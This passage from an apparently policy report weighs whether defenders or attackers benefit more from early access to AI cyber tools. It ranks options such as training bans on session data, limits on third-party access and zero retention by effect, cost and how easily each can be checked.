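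The rise in attacks doesn't prove that giving defenders early access has failed, either. Glasswing looks for unknown flaws in major software, whereas these attackers used known weaknesses against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. Nobody knows how many attacks the new fixes have prevented. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI, so there is no agreed way to compare the two.

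Defenders probably gain more than attackers where one organisation controls the software and can quickly send a fix to every user, as Mozilla can with Firefox, and less where old systems stay unpatched for years. So it is plausible that defenders gain more in well-maintained software, but unproven that they do overall.

### Ranking the options

The table ranks the options by how much they would reduce the spread of attack skill relative to their cost, and by how easily someone could check them. The order is a judgement, and each effect is rated relative to the others.

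| Rank | Option | Effect | Cost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban training on sessions from everyone in a trusted access programme, with feedback buttons off | Large for individuals and small teams, who have the weakest protection now | Low | Users can see their settings, but only insiders can see the training data |
| 2 | Extend the ban to derived data and let an embedded assessor trace samples | Moderate, on a route that is otherwise invisible | Moderate, mostly record-keeping | Good for the assessor, while the public sees only the conclusion |
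| 3 | Put a ban on training other models with outputs into the programme's own terms | Potentially large, because copies have no safeguards | Low, if defenders can get permission to train private models | Hard |
| 4 | Forbid third-party access | Moderate, because fewer people can misuse or copy the model | Moderate for small firms that depend on outside services | Fairly easy for the developer, through account and network controls |
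| 5 | Keep the most dangerous findings secret | Large for a specific method, small for general skill | Moderate, because some defenders get less warning | Publication is easy to see, but internal reuse isn't |
| 6 | Require zero retention for every defender | Complete for the sessions themselves | High, unless monitoring in customers' own storage works as well | Partial, through storage settings and access logs |
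| 7 | Add trusted access programmes to the EU's summaries | Small, because it discloses training without preventing it | Low | Easy to read but hard to verify |

Zero retention ranks low despite its strong effect because a ban on training achieves much of the same result and still allows monitoring. For customers who don't trust the developer to keep that ban, zero retention would rank first. If an embedded assessor checked whether the developer was keeping the ban and published the findings, these customers would have a reason to accept the ban instead.
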